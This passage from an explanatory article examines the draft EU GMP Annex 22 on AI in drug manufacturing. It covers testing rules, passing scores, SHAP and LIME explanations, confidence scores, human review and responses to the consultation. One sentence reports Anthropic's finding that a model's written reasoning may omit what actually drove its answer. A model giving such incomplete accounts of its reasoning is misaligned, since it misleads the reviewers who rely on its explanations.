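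Counting the deviations rated high risk could have exposed this much earlier. If one in ten deviations at comparable sites is high risk, the chance of finding none in a run of 30 is only about 4%. The client now requires a formal assessment before using the tool at a new site. This is one consultant's account and gives no error rates, but it shows why a company may need to review outputs in groups as well as individually.

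*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, warns that reviewers can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it thoroughly. The federation thinks this may be more common with language models because their output resembles a person's.

### Which models draft Annex 22 would allow

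The proposed Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) would cover AI. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of inspection authorities, consulted on a draft from July to October 2025. According to IFPMA, EU annexes have the force of regulation. Factories outside Europe that export to the EU are also expected to follow them.

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models that learn from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It calls these uses critical. A model in a critical use would have to be static (it doesn't keep learning during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies could use them for other work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that the output was suitable.

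A master production record determines what goes into every batch, so writing one seems to be a critical use. But a company could argue that the AI's impact is indirect if a person reviews the record before anyone follows it. ISPE (2025), an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, complained that the draft never defines "direct impact" and predicted that companies would interpret the term too cautiously.

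Determinism doesn't make a model accurate. A deterministic camera system that mistakes a scratch for a crack will make the same mistake whenever it processes the same image. And drug companies already use methods whose results vary. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, gives the example of potency tests on living cells, which companies control by measuring the variation and setting limits.

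Drapeau thinks the harder problem is that language models combine varying output with other features that make test results less reliable. A manufacturer usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that its test cases weren't in it. The vendor may also change the model after the manufacturer has tested it. These are better reasons for caution than varying output alone, but they don't apply equally to every language model. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can at least keep the model from changing.

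### Test data and acceptance criteria

The draft has detailed testing rules for the models it allows. For a camera system that looks for cracked vials, an expert in the process would set the passing score before testing began, a step PathAI hadn't documented for its first test of AIM-NASH. The test images would have to include both rare and common defects, with enough of each type to give a reliable result. Several experts might confirm the correct label for each vial, and the company would have to justify any use of AI-generated test data.

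The company would also have to keep the test data away from the model's developers, log all access, and record how many times it used the data. The count matters because choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the same test images inflates the chosen version's score, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment. If a company is too small to separate its developers from the staff with access to the test data, someone who has seen the data could work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

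The model's passing score must at least match the performance of the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 90% of cracked vials, the camera has to catch at least 90%. Suppose it catches 47 of 50 cracked vials in a test. Its score is 94%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 99%. If it catches 470 of 500, the range narrows to about 92% to 96%, which is enough to show that it beats the inspectors. A factory that cracks one vial in 10,000 would have to make five million vials to collect 500 cracked ones, so it would probably have to break some on purpose, and those might look different from vials that crack in production.

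Drapeau writes that most companies have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. The rule would force them to measure it, which could be useful even if they then decided not to buy the camera.

### Explaining a single decision

Draft Annex 22 goes further than the FDA's seven-step framework because it would require explanations of individual outputs. During testing, the company would record which features of the data contributed to each decision, using methods such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Someone would have to check whether those features were relevant before approving the test results.

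SHAP divides a model's prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model predicts a batch's chance of failing, and its average prediction is 10%. Knowing only the temperature raises the prediction to 30%, knowing only the humidity raises it to 20%, and knowing both raises it to 60%. Temperature therefore adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after humidity. SHAP averages these and gives temperature a score of 30 points. Humidity adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after temperature, so its score is 20. The two scores add up to the whole rise from 10% to 60%.

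These scores describe the model and may be misleading about the batch. Suppose heat does not harm the product, but a seal tends to leak in summer, so the model learned to associate hot days with failures. SHAP would still attribute 30 points to temperature, and a manager who cooled the room would not fix the leak.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. With a photo of a vial, it might hide different patches and find that hiding the neck makes the model much less likely to reject the vial. The formula approximates the model only near that one image, so it may misrepresent how the model treats other vials. A heat map shows similar information by coloring the areas that most influenced the result.

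These methods are most useful for catching a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason. If every cracked vial in the training and test photos was on a blue tray, the model could score perfectly by looking for blue trays. Accuracy figures wouldn't reveal this, but a heat map that highlighted the tray probably would. A similar check might have shown that the tool Bhandari's client had depended heavily on the word "sterile".

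A heat map that highlights the neck of the vial is less informative, because it shows which area influenced the model's output, but the mark there could still be a harmless scratch. IFPMA suggests that in factories it may be enough to understand what an output means in context, without knowing why the model produced it. That is reasonable for everyday use, because an inspector can examine the vial. The blue tray example is a good reason to ask for explanations during testing, which is the only time the draft requires them.

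Drapeau points out that a language model's written explanation of its answer is just more output from the same model. Anthropic's tests showed that a model's reasoning trace may leave out something that influenced its answer. A fluent explanation could therefore make a reviewer more confident without providing better evidence.

### Confidence scores and human review

Under the draft, a model that classifies products would also log a confidence score for each decision, where applicable. If the score was very low, the company should consider having the model mark the product "undecided". For example, if a camera system marked 2% of vials "undecided", staff would inspect 200 of every 10,000 by hand. This would not catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence, and the section on confidence doesn't require companies to show that a score of 95% means the model is right 95% of the time.

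ISPE argues that better measures exist, including for generative models. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes count heavily. Calculating the score requires knowing the right answer. Drapeau adds that the probabilities a language model assigns to words don't measure whether its statements are true.

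Companies could do less testing if a person makes the final decision with the model's help. They would then have to describe that person's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the person's training and consistency, as for any other manual task. For some critical processes, the person might have to review or test every output. Bhandari thinks companies will find this harder than testing software, because few have experience showing that a person reviews consistently.

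Reviewing every output can also take a lot of time. If a tool produces 2,000 outputs a month and each takes five minutes to check, the work takes 167 hours, about one full-time job. ISPE would prefer software that monitors the outputs and sends only unusual ones to an expert. What happened at the packaging site partly supports this idea, since people approved every rating there and missed a pattern that simple monitoring by site would have revealed. But software can flag only the kinds of problem it has been set up to detect.

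Drapeau proposes testing the reviewers as well. Drug companies already test staff who do sterile filling by having them run the whole process with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug. If microbes grow in the liquid, both the staff and the equipment fail the test. Similarly, a company could plant an invented reference or a changed fact in an AI-written document and see whether the reviewer finds it under normal time pressure. The result would apply only to that reviewer using that version of the system for that task.

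### The consultation

The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). ISPE wanted to let companies use generative and continuously learning models in critical work if they could justify it based on the risk. It objected to dividing uses into critical and non-critical, and recommended a graded scale like the FDA's. LifeFactFuture, a Finnish research and industry consortium, opposed "categorical bans" in *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22* and warned that they would put European companies at a disadvantage to American ones. IFPMA called the draft too prescriptive and wanted to start from existing manufacturing rules.

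These groups mention the burden on companies but don't estimate its cost, so regulators can't easily weigh it against the errors the rules might prevent. But the case for a graded scale doesn't depend on those figures. A language model that suggests a heading for a batch record and one that sets the dose could both be part of a critical process, and applying the same ban to both would make little sense.

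The EMA is reconsidering the ban. In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's inspectors' working group, said the drafters were deciding whether to base the rules on a model's impact and risk rather than on whether it is deterministic. The agency then held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. The questions it sent to experts, which appear in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, show why it was cautious. It asked whether safeguards can reliably catch invented data, whether adding human oversight is enough to ensure accuracy and accountability, and whether some decisions are too critical even with both.

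In February the EMA expected to publish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on November 4, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and appears to have remained one in early December.

### Responsible people or restricted models

The FDA's approach to Purolea covers any tool, including ones that don't exist yet. It also lets a careful company use a language model to draft a procedure that its staff then check and validate. But the FDA found Purolea's failures only after the company had sold the drugs. Purolea's quality unit already had a legal duty to review the documents, and a rule that makes someone responsible can't ensure that they are competent.

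A restriction on models would apply before anyone makes a batch. Inspectors could enforce it fairly easily for a camera on a production line, but much less easily for documents, because a procedure written by a language model can look just like one written by a person. The FDA learned about Purolea's AI agents because the company told its investigators. Under a ban, a company like Purolea would have good reason to say nothing, as authors do when disclosing AI use could hurt their papers.

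The ban would also fail to address much of what went wrong at Purolea. Without AI, the company would still have needed to test its products for microbes and to have someone who knew that validation was required.

For written documents, inspectors could instead ask for evidence that doesn't depend on who the author was. The company could give a source for each limit in a specification, such as a published standard or its own test results, and the validation data that support each procedure. The reviewer could also keep a copy showing what they checked and changed. An inspector could then pick a few limits and trace them to their sources, which would test the review better than looking for a signature.
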